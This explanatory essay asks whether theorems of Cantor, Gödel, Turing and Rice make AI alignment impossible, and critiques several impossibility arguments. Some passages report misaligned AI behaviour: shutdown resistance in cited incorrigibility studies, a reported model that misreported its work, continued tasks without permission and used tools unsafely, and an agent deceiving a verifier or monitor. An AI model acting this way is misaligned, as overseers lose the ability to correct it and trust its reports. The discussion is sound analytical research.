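# Do mathematical impossibility theorems limit AI alignment? How to judge arguments from Gödel, Turing, Rice and Cantor

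## The theorems and the questions about AI they are applied to

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, or what human values require. Most research on it is experimental, but a smaller literature draws on mathematical logic. It uses theorems that Georg Cantor, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice proved between 1891 and 1953 to argue that no possible method can achieve some part of alignment. For example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's work to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm humans.

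Arguments of this kind bear on whether anyone can write down exactly how an AI system ought to behave, and whether anyone can show that a given system does behave that way. An exact statement of which behaviour is wrong or allowed is a specification. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets its specification. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction using a "judge", a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns True or False. "Outer alignment" is the problem of finding a judge that captures human values, and "inner alignment" concerns whether a model satisfies the judge on every input.

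In an example of the first problem, designers want a game-playing agent to finish the game but reward it for its score, and it finds an odd trick that scores more than finishing would. The agent meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. In the second kind of failure, the specification is right and the model satisfies it during training, but the model does something else once in use. Verification requires more than inner alignment, because a model might satisfy the judge on every input without anyone being able to prove it.

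### Cantor's diagonal argument

The later theorems all reuse an argument that Cantor published in 1891. Take infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and suppose someone offers a numbered list of them, going on forever, and claims that every such sequence is somewhere on it. The list might begin like this:

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
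| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the diagonal, in bold, with every digit swapped. It differs from sequence 1 in the first digit, from sequence 2 in the second, and from sequence *n* in the *n*th, so it is not on the list. Adding it at the top gives a longer list, whose own diagonal yields another missing sequence. Mathematicians call a collection countable if some numbered list contains all of it. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the binary sequences are not.

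Textbooks usually present the argument with decimal expansions of real numbers, but *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (2021) points out that Cantor did not originally do so. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* includes a translated passage in which Cantor considers functions that take only the values 0 and 1. He supposes that a single two-variable function φ(*x*, *z*) yields each of these functions for some choice of *z*. He then defines *g*(*x*) as whichever of 0 and 1 differs from φ(*x*, *x*). No choice *z*₀ can yield *g*, because *g*(*z*₀) would then equal φ(*z*₀, *z*₀), which it differs from by definition. Here φ is the table and *g* is the bottom row. This version does not require the rows to form a numbered list. Yanofsky adds that the diagonal is only the simplest path through the table, and that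 any path that picks one entry from each column and reaches every row would also work.

The argument implies that there are tasks that no program performs. A program is a finite text, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, which makes them countable. A yes-or-no task on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on is a binary sequence whose *n*th digit is the right answer for *n*, and these sequences are uncountable, so there are more tasks than programs. But counting does not produce an example of a task that no program performs, and one might reasonably suspect that nobody would ever want any of these tasks done.

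### The halting problem

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gave an example of a task that people want done but that no mechanical procedure can do. Turing first had to define a mechanical procedure. His machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone accepts, is that such machines can carry out every procedure a person could follow mechanically. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour. A language or device that can do the same, given unlimited memory and time, is Turing-complete, as general-purpose programming languages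 are.

Turing used Cantor's diagonal argument to show that no machine can sort the machines that print digits forever, which he called circle-free, from those that eventually stop printing digits. A machine that could do this could list the circle-free machines and print a new sequence whose *n*th digit differs from the *n*th digit printed by the *n*th machine. The new sequence would differ from every sequence on the list, but it would also have to be on the list because a machine prints it. This contradiction does not show that the computable sequences are uncountable. They are countable, because the machines that print them are. It shows that no machine can compute the diagonal sequence. To do so, a machine would first have to exclude the machines that stop printing, since some of them have no *n*th digit to change.

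Turing worried that such a quick proof would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a second one without the swapping. If a sorting machine existed, it could be used to build a machine that goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, tests whether each describes a circle-free machine, and, for the *r*th one it finds, computes and prints that machine's *r*th digit. Every stage would finish, so the new machine would itself be circle-free. But eventually it would reach its own number and have to find its own *r*th digit by computing its first *r* digits, which means repeating the computation it is already doing. It would get stuck, so it would not be circle-free after all. Turing used this result to prove that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

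Later textbooks recast the result as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose there is a program *H* that takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Build a program *D* that takes a program text *p* and calls *H* to find out what *p* does with its own text as input. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops.
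3. *D* is a program, so it has a text, *d*. Run *D* on *d*.
4. If *D* stops, then *H* must have output "runs forever" for this very case, and *H* was wrong. If *D* loops, *H* must have output "halts", and was wrong again. So *H* does not exist.

This is Cantor's table with programs as rows, program texts as columns, and "halts" or "runs forever" in each cell. Swapping every entry on the diagonal gives the behaviour of *D*.

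The contradiction follows only if, as step 1 assumes, *H* always finishes, is always right, and covers all programs, including one that contains *H*. A program that runs *p* on *x* and prints "halts" if *p* stops is never wrong and catches every case of halting, but it gives no answer when *p* runs forever. Because such a program exists, logicians call the halting problem semi-decidable. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable if none does.

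"Undecidable" therefore describes a class of questions, never a single one. For one program and one input, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two one-line programs ("print yes" or "print no") outputs it, even if nobody knows which. When Alfonseca and colleagues define the halting problem, they note that its undecidability does not rule out predicting whether particular programs halt, only predicting this for all programs.

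### Rice's theorem

Because halting is undecidable, one can prove that another problem is undecidable by reduction, which means showing that any solver for it would also solve halting. The proof starts with a halting question and turns it into an instance of the new problem. People new to the technique often get this direction backwards. By 1970 four mathematicians had used reductions to show that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has integer solutions. Some individual equations are easy to settle. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 2 has four integer solutions, and *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Reduction from halting also proves Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine, for every logical sentence, whether some finite structure makes it true.

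Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, dealt with a whole family of problems at once. In modern terms his theorem is this:

**Every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable.**

A property is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program produces for each input, so two programs that compute the same thing either both have the property or both lack it, even if their code differs. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. "Programs" means all programs in some Turing-complete language.

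The proof is a reduction from halting. Suppose some algorithm decides a non-trivial semantic property *P*. Let *loop* be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that *loop* lacks *P*. (If it has *P*, work with the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one decides the other.) Because *P* is non-trivial, some program *b* has it. Now take any program *a* and input *i* for which someone wants to know whether *a* halts, and write a new program *t*:

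- on any input *j*, first run *a* on *i* and throw away the result;
- then run *b* on *j* and return whatever *b* returns.

If *a* halts on *i*, the first line only delays *t*, which then computes exactly what *b* computes and so has *P*. If *a* runs forever on *i*, *t* never reaches its second line, so it computes exactly what *loop* computes and lacks *P*. Applying the supposed algorithm to the text of *t*, without ever running *t*, would therefore determine whether *a* halts on *i*. No algorithm can do that for every *a* and *i*, so the supposed algorithm does not exist.

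For example, let *P* be "returns the word DELETE on at least one input", and let *b* be a program that only returns DELETE. Then *t* returns DELETE if and only if *a* halts on *i*. A method that reliably sorted programs that sometimes return DELETE from those that never do would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction for their main theorem, with an instruction named HarmHumans() in place of DELETE. Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem directly to the property "the judge returns True for this model's output on every input" and conclude that no algorithm decides it for an arbitrary AI model.

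Both adjectives in the theorem matter. Alfonseca and colleagues, when they come to cite Rice, leave out "semantic" and state the result for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. In that form it is false. Some machines have fewer than a hundred states and some do not, and one finds out by counting. The examples they go on to list are semantic, among them whether a machine accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. A few cases show where the boundary runs:

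| Question about a program | Semantic? | Non-trivial? | Decidable for all programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its text shorter than 1,000 characters? | No | Yes | Yes, by counting |
| Does it stay within 500 squares of tape on this input? | No | Yes | Yes, by a bounded run |
| Does it compute some computable function? | Yes | No, all do | Yes, always "yes" |
| Does it solve the halting problem? | Yes | No, none does | Yes, always "no" |
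| Does it return DELETE on some input? | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is a variant of an example in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College. It is less obvious than the others because it concerns what a machine does when it runs. It is still not semantic in Rice's sense, since two programs can compute the same function while one uses far more memory. A machine with *k* states and *m* symbols that stays within a fixed stretch of 500 squares has at most *k* × 500 × *m*^500 possible configurations. If we run a machine for one step more than that, it will have left the stretch, stopped, or repeated a configuration, and a deterministic machine that repeats a configuration will loop forever. The number of steps is enormous but finite, so the property is decidable.

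A question that Rice's theorem does not cover can still be undecidable. One example is whether a machine ever prints a given symbol on its tape, which Turing proved undecidable before Rice published his theorem. Rice's theorem does not cover this question because the answer can depend on the machine's intermediate steps as well as the function it computes.

Restricting attention to programs that always halt does not always remove the undecidability. Rice proved a second version of his theorem for functions that give an output for every input, and for these any non-trivial property of the whole set of outputs is still undecidable. For example, given *a* and *i*, write a program that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i* for *n* steps, and returns 7 if *a* has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, and it returns 7 on some input exactly when *a* halts on *i*.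 So no algorithm can determine whether a program ever returns 7, even among programs that always halt. But if a program always halts, anyone can find out whether it returns 7 on a particular input, such as 3, by running it.

Rice concluded that no effective general method extracts any information about a set from a program that enumerates it. He added in the next sentence, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

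In verification, a verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. If "safe" is a non-trivial semantic property, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always finishes and is both sound and complete over all programs, because such a verifier would decide the property.

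### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's theorems concern what theories can prove. They come up in arguments about both AI questions because a proof that a system is safe has to be a proof in some theory, and a specification has to be a statement in some language.

A formal theory consists of axioms in an exact language together with rules for deriving further statements. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement of its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. "Sound" and "complete" are also used of verifiers, in related senses. In both uses, soundness means that no results are wrong and completeness means that none are missing. A theory is effectively listed if a machine can print all its theorems one after another. Any theory whose axioms a machine can recognise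 is effectively listed, because the machine can go through all finite texts and print the last line of each one that is a correct proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem with the improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. In the terms used here:

**Any consistent, effectively listed theory that contains enough arithmetic is incomplete.**

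Robinson arithmetic is already enough, although it has only seven axioms, about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and cannot even prove that *x* + *y* always equals *y* + *x*. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) shows in detail that this theory can represent every computable function. Each program has a formula in the theory, and whenever the program returns *y* on input *x*, the theory proves that the output is *y*. Oberhoff calls this Turing completeness in a quite literal sense, with the formula as the program's source code.

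Statements about addition and multiplication can be statements about programs because a program's run can be encoded as a number. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* (Friedman, 2023) uses Gödel's method, which adds one to each number in a list and makes the results the exponents of successive primes. The list 2, 0, 1 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 gives the list back. The complete record of a run that halts is a finite list, so a single number can encode it. "Program *a* halts on input *i*" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a correct record of *a* running on *i* and stopping". The laborious part is defining "correct record" using only addition, multiplication and logical symbols, which Gödel found a way to do.

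Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* derives incompleteness from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a theory *F* is sound, complete and able to express statements about halting, and that a program can list its theorems. To find out whether program *a* halts on input *i*, print the theorems of *F* one by one until either "*a* halts on *i*" or its negation appears. One of them must appear because *F* is complete, and it must be true because *F* is sound. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such *F* exists.

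This proves slightly less than the theorem, because it assumes that *F* is sound, while the theorem assumes only that *F* is consistent. A consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Aaronson removes the need to assume soundness by replacing the halting problem with an easier task, which he calls consistent guessing. Given a program that accepts, rejects or runs forever, the task is to output "accept" if it accepts and "reject" if it rejects. If the program runs forever, either output is allowed, but there must be one.

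No program can do even this. If one could, a small change would turn it into a program *Q* that takes any program's text and always halts, either accepting or rejecting. *Q* would reject if that program accepts its own text, and accept if that program rejects its own text. Run on its own text, *Q* would therefore have to reject if it accepts and accept if it rejects, which is a contradiction.

But a complete and consistent *F* would make consistent guessing possible. An algorithm could list the theorems of *F* until it reached "this program accepts" or its negation, then output "accept" or "reject" to match. If the program stops, the record of its run is finite and can be checked in *F*, so *F* proves the correct statement. Because *F* is consistent, it does not also prove the opposite. So *F* cannot be both complete and consistent. A reader of the post pointed out that Stephen Kleene had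 essentially the same proof in a 1967 textbook.

A theory that fails any one of the three conditions can be complete. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so it is trivially complete. A theory that takes every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom is consistent and complete, but no machine can list its axioms. Some consistent, listable theories are complete because they contain too little arithmetic. Examples are the theory of whole numbers with addition alone, Euclidean geometry in its standard first-order form, and the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which cannot single out the whole numbers. All three are also decidable. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. This is true of systems meant to serve as a foundation for all of mathematics, but not of every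 formal system.

In the first theorem, unprovability is always relative to a theory. Whatever *F* fails to prove, some other theory does prove, if only by adopting it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that the theorem shows some truths to be unprovable in an absolute sense as a common misunderstanding. Still, nobody can complete a theory by adding axioms this way, since each enlarged theory that still meets the theorem's conditions has statements it can neither prove nor refute. The encyclopedia also separates two uses of "undecidable". A single statement is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it, while a class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers them all. Essays that switch between the two uses can lead readers to mistake a missing axiom for a missing algorithm, or the reverse.

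Gödel's own proof went by another route, which leads on to his second theorem. He constructed a sentence *G* for which *F* proves that *G* holds if and only if *F* does not prove *G*. Suppose *F* did prove *G*. Proofs are checkable, so *F* would also prove that it proves *G*, and from that it would derive the negation of *G*. Then *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, and *G* is true. That last piece of reasoning is elementary enough for *F* itself to carry out, provided *F* contains a little more arithmetic than the first theorem needs. *F* therefore proves "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If it also proved its own consistency it would prove *G*, which a consistent *F* cannot do. Hence the second incompleteness theorem:

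**No consistent, effectively listed theory that contains enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.**

Such theories can still be proved consistent by methods that go beyond them. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a principle of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers and that arithmetic itself cannot prove. Löb's theorem (1955) extends Gödel's result to statements of the form "if this theory proves *A*, then *A* is true".

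In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere showed that a single scheme underlies many of these results, and Yanofsky later restated it without Lawvere's technical language. For any table *f*(*x*, *y*) and any operation α that changes every possible entry, the function *g*(*x*) = α(*f*(*x*, *x*)) matches no row of the table, because a match at row *t* would require *f*(*t*, *t*) to equal α(*f*(*t*, *t*)). This is Cantor's theorem when the table contains 0s and 1s, and Turing's when it records which programs halt. The scheme also works in reverse. If a table does contain every such *g*, then α must leave some possible entry unchanged. Gödel's first theorem, Rice's theorem and Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth all follow from this reversed form.

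## Decide whether a theorem is being applied or only used as an analogy

Lawvere's scheme covers so many results that people tend to see it wherever something refers to itself, whether that is a mind thinking about minds or an AI checking another AI. But the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice each have conditions, and they imply nothing about a case that does not meet them. To apply one of them to AI, an argument has to define three things exactly enough for a reader to check those conditions:

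- the AI system: which programs it could be, and how much memory and time they have;
- the property: what counts as unsafe or misaligned, and whether that depends only on what a program computes;
- the verifier: whether it is an algorithm that must always finish and never be wrong, a theory in which someone has to find a proof, or something else.

Alfonseca and colleagues define all three, though readers may dispute their definitions. When an argument leaves one of them undefined, the theorem is only an analogy. The conclusion may still be true, but only the argument's other evidence supports it. A quick check is to remove the theorem and see whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion.

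The logician Torkel Franzén collected comparisons of this kind in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). Zach's review of the book repeats a claim from Internet discussions that Gödel's theorems show the Bible to be either inconsistent or incomplete. They don't, because the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, and neither is a constitution or a moral code. Reading a constitution or a moral code may well reveal contradictions or unsettled cases, but Gödel's theorems don't imply them.

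Other mistakes start from something true. If Gödel's theorems apply to a sound theory, one can add either the statement that the theory is consistent or the negation of that statement without producing a contradiction. But the negation is false, because a sound theory is consistent, so the two extensions are not equally correct. The result therefore doesn't support the "postmodern condition" that some writers infer from it, in which many rival systems of mathematics exist side by side.

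A loose comparison can sometimes become an application if someone makes its terms precise, and Zach thinks Franzén is sometimes too dismissive. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking both argued that a complete theory of physics is impossible because it would contain arithmetic. Franzén replied that the incompleteness concerns the arithmetical part and implies nothing about how completely the theory describes the physical world. Zach agrees, but points out that one could define what counts as a physical statement and what "complete" means for a physical theory. In 1983 Stewart Shapiro used a precise argument similar to Hawking's against Hartry Field's attempt to do science without numbers.

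### Five meanings of "impossible"

Even a theorem that someone applies correctly proves one particular thing, and "alignment is impossible" could mean at least five:

- No method decides every case.
- Nobody can prove that this system is safe.
- No safe system exists.
- Nobody can predict what the system will do.
- Nobody can control what the system does.

Most readers probably take it to mean that no safe system exists, but that does not follow from undecidability, unprovability or unpredictability. Some very small programs show this, if "safe" means that a program never returns the word DELETE.

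Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Some programs are still safe, such as one that only ever returns HELLO. Undecidability even guarantees that safe programs exist, because if there were none, an algorithm that always answered "unsafe" would be right every time and the question would be decidable. The theorem doesn't rule out programs that are both safe and useful either, because it applies to a property only if some program has it.

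For unprovability, suppose *F* is a consistent theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem. A program searches through all the proofs in *F* and returns DELETE if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. No such proof exists because *F* is consistent, so the program is safe. But *F* cannot prove that the program is safe, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that the program is safe.

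Being predictable is different from being safe. Nobody can predict what a program that rolls a fair die will return, but it will be a number from 1 to 6 and never a command such as DELETE. A time bomb is very predictable and still dangerous. Control does not always require prediction either. The owner of a dog on a short lead can keep it within two metres without knowing which way it will pull next.

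*The Alignment Trap* (2025) moves from a claim that safety is hard to verify to a claim that it is impossible. It offers a proof that verifying whether a system is safe is a coNP-complete problem. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case an example of unsafe behaviour. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. All of them are decidable, though, and many individual cases are easy. The paper nevertheless concludes that a "safety-critical AI system", in the traditional engineering sense, is "a logical impossibility". It also argues from geometry, statistics and information theory, but the complexity result does not support this conclusion. If no system were safe, verification would be trivial because the answer would always be "no".

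### Haider's five constraints on containment

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that five constraints together make complete control of superintelligent AI impossible. Complete control here means both fully predicting the AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. By that definition, nobody has complete control of the harmless die-rolling program either, so the thesis is weaker than it sounds.

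Haider calls one constraint incompleteness and illustrates it with the command "Disobey this order". An AI that obeys it disobeys it, and one that disobeys it obeys it. The example comes from Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents it as a proof inspired by Gödel's. Haider describes such orders only as "analogous to Gödel's unprovable statements". Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them, because the example involves no formal theory, no arithmetic, and nothing that anyone is trying to prove.

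The analogy is also loose. Gödel's sentence is about provability, and it is true if the theory is consistent. "Disobey this order" is more like the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". It shows that "obey" has no consistent meaning for this order. An AI could print an error message and wait for the next order. Yampolskiy would count that as a loss of control, but it doesn't seem to harm anyone.

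The paradox, which is the step that resembles Gödel's, also applies only to explicit control, one of four types that Yampolskiy distinguishes. He illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it has judged that the passenger could use a workout. Few people want explicit control, and Yampolskiy himself writes that a machine that follows orders precisely is not desirable. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. He rejects delegated control on separate, philosophical grounds, arguing that an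 AI carrying out the wishes of an idealised future humanity would be serving people who are not us.

Haider's constraint of indeterminacy rests on two philosophical claims, not on any theorem: Hume's point that facts alone do not imply what one ought to do, and the thesis that no set of universal rules captures morality.

Incorrigibility, an AI's resistance to correction or shutdown, has more substantial support. Haider cites a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI that was supposed to follow shutdown commands may ignore them if its reward function gives them too little value. Haider also cites Nate Soares and colleagues' analysis of an agent designed to be indifferent to being shut down. Such an agent will not make even a small sacrifice to keep its shutdown mechanism working or to build it into its successors. This is evidence about particular designs, and its strength does not depend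 on Gödel's theorems.

The argument for unverifiability comes closer to applying a theorem. An appendix takes a formal system *S* and a statement *A*, "This AI is safe", and uses Löb's theorem: if *S* proves "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true", then *S* also proves *A*. Haider then supposes that *A* is false, notes that *S* would still prove it, and concludes that *S* cannot reliably prove its own safety. But *S* would prove a false statement only if *S* were unsound, which is an extra assumption. Löb's theorem does prevent a consistent *S* from proving, for every statement, that if *S* proves it then it is true, but this doesn't rule out a proof in *S* that a particular program is safe. Such a proof is easy for a program that only returns HELLO.

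Only the last constraint, incomputability, rests on a theorem that has actually been applied, the one by Alfonseca and colleagues. It shows that no method can decide every case. Haider extends this result to containment by assuming that an effective containment strategy must simulate the AI's behaviour in all possible scenarios, but disconnecting a machine from the internet requires no simulation. Haider does discuss isolation, and fairly objects that it sacrifices much of the AI's usefulness and that the AI might exploit any channel left open. However, these objections don't depend on computability.

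Haider ends by recommending risk management, with human oversight and monitoring while systems run. This advice is reasonable because nobody knows how to make such systems perfectly safe, and it does not depend on the five constraints being theorems.

### Ellen and Landry's case that control is unsolvable

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue for the much stronger claim that no method could keep artificial general intelligence safe in the long run and that it would eventually cause human extinction. They use the term to mean machinery that learns across many domains and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people.

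Their argument has two stages. The first is that any control method is a feedback loop that senses the surroundings, models them, simulates what will happen, compares the result with some standard and corrects the difference. Each step loses information or takes time, and the controller is simpler than the machinery and the world it has to track, so it will fail to prevent some harmful effects. The second stage is that selection will make parts more common if they happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them persist, whatever goals anyone gave the system. Artificial parts need, and can tolerate, conditions far outside the narrow range that humans can survive, so over time the machinery would change the planet toward the conditions its parts need.

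Ellen has compared the reasoning to Gödel's theorems, but only as a teaching aid, and does not claim to have a mathematical proof. Landry's version uses his own formal notation, and he has worked with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of part of the argument. The argument does not rely on Gödel's theorems, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed application of them. Its success depends on whether its empirical premises are true.

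One objection is that failures in semiconductor factories do not build up until everybody in the factory is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. Ellen replies that factories depend on a human economy, which would stop running them if they harmed too many people, and that self-sufficient machinery would not be under this pressure. That difference is real, but the machinery would still have its own controls, and people or AI systems might also influence which variants survive. Ellen accepts that no control is complete and says the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed. This seems right, and a theorem about perfect control would not settle that question. Answering it requires comparing two quantities, and neither stage of the argument includes an estimate of either.

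Ellen also compares the search for safe AI to the search for perpetual motion. A precise, extensively tested law of physics ruled out perpetual motion, but nobody has yet found a comparable law about control.

### Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey

Writers who argue from analogy often say that dozens of impossibility results all support the same conclusion. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty and sorts them by mechanism. Limits on deduction include the theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice. Indistinguishability results concern different causes that produce the same data, and induction results concern the many models that fit any finite experience. Trade-off results include Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system has all of several desirable properties. The rest concern intractable problems, which have solutions that take too many resources to find.

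The most useful part is a table that records whether each result has a proof, often with a reservation. Some of the entries, in plainer words:

| Claim | Proven? | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm decides a non-trivial semantic property (Rice) | Yes | None |
| People cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence | Yes, but not rigorously | Holds under "degenerate conditions" |
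| Nobody can predict exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Yes, but not rigorously | "Superhuman" lacks a clear definition |
| Nobody can interrupt an intelligent agent | No | Holds only under limited assumptions |
| Some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible | No | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| No set of rules captures morality | No | None |

The claim about staying in control comes from Yampolskiy's earlier version of the argument with the paradoxical order. He and Brcic point out that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to an agent's attempts to control itself. They call this counter-intuitive and ask for more research into what explicit control assumes. A less charitable reading is that the proof probably uses a bad definition of control, since it implies that nobody can control themselves.

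Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are "too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit application". One example is the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which implies that the simplest of the optimal regulators of a system must behave like a model of that system. They note that the theorem concerns optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A household thermostat, for example, works well enough without a model of the weather. A year later Yampolskiy dropped this qualification. He argued that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it, and that Ross Ashby, the theorem's co-author, had shown that control requires a model.

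The survey concludes that nobody can ever prove an AI is 100% safe, although probabilistic guarantees are attainable. It gives two reasons: deductive systems have limits, and AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. The second reason is sound, since a proof about a program does not rule out a faulty chip. The first is too broad, because Yampolskiy concedes in his 2022 paper that a tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

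### Whether someone must first show that alignment is solvable

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that doesn't depend on any of the theorems. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. Nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that advanced AI can be controlled in principle, so on this view the people who work on control have skipped that step.

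He quotes several people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, objects that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success refutes it. Yudkowsky also says that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or mean "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had always meant the second. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, because clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

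These replies seem right about research. The practice Yampolskiy describes makes sense for precisely stated problems, such as whether a given program halts on a given input. He defines the control problem as how people can stay safely in charge of an intelligence greater than their own while still benefiting from it. No one can show that this problem is solvable or unsolvable until someone makes it precise, which is a large part of the research. Engineers also usually show that a problem is solvable by solving it. The lack of a proof either way is not evidence about whether control is possible.

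The argument is much stronger as advice about what to build. If a failure could kill everyone, a developer who cannot show that a system is safe has a good reason not to switch it on, whether or not control is possible in principle.

### What an analogy is good for

A comparison with Gödel's theorems does no harm if the writer labels it as an analogy. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents results in which a language model must give up one desirable property to get another, and remarks that Gödel's theorems have a similar shape. It calls this a "historical analogy for orientation" and states that its results are neither reductions to Gödel's theorems nor corollaries of them, so a reader can skip the comparison without missing any of the argument.

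An analogy can also help identify possible problems. In the proof that halting is undecidable, the program *D* runs the checker *H* on *D*'s own code and then does the opposite of what *H* predicts. A real AI system may not have its checker's code, but the proof is a reason to ask what misbehavior the checker could miss if the system could guess the checker's output.

Brcic and Yampolskiy examine a case like this without using a diagonal argument. One agent makes a decision, an explainer gives a simplified account of it, and a verifier accepts or rejects the decision based on that account. Unless the verifier sees the full record of the computation, many accounts fit the same decision, and some make a harmful decision look benign. A dishonest agent therefore gains more the better it can model the explainer and the verifier. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, and they note that courts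 and politics already work this way without AI. But researchers can test the idea, for instance by training a model against one monitor and measuring whether it deceives that monitor more often than one it wasn't trained against. Unlike the resemblance to Turing's proof, the results would be evidence for or against the idea.

### Pessimism without a theorem

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Evidence like this is strong but narrow, because it shows that one model misbehaved and the next might do better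 or worse.

A week or so later the computer scientist Stuart Russell commented on the cancellation, under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* in The Information. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), his doubts rest mainly on a problem with what he calls the standard model of AI, rather than on the test results or a theorem. In that model, people fix an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This was fine for a laboratory robot that could only roll to the elevator and greet visitors, because people could foresee most of what it might do. Giving a powerful system in the real world a fixed objective is more like King Midas's wish. Midas stated exactly what he wanted, and his food, drink and family turned to gold.

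So Russell means that a machine that knows perfectly what people want is unattainable, and he now regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean that. His argument is about specification, and it has to be judged on its support, which is experience and a myth. It is also compatible with safe AI. Yampolskiy quotes Russell's earlier remark that solving the safety problem "well enough to move forward" seems feasible but not easy. In October Russell called for mandatory government certification of AI models before release, as with passenger aircraft. Certification would put the burden of proof on each model's developer, and it would have little point if no model could ever pass.

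## Ask whether the claim concerns every program or one program

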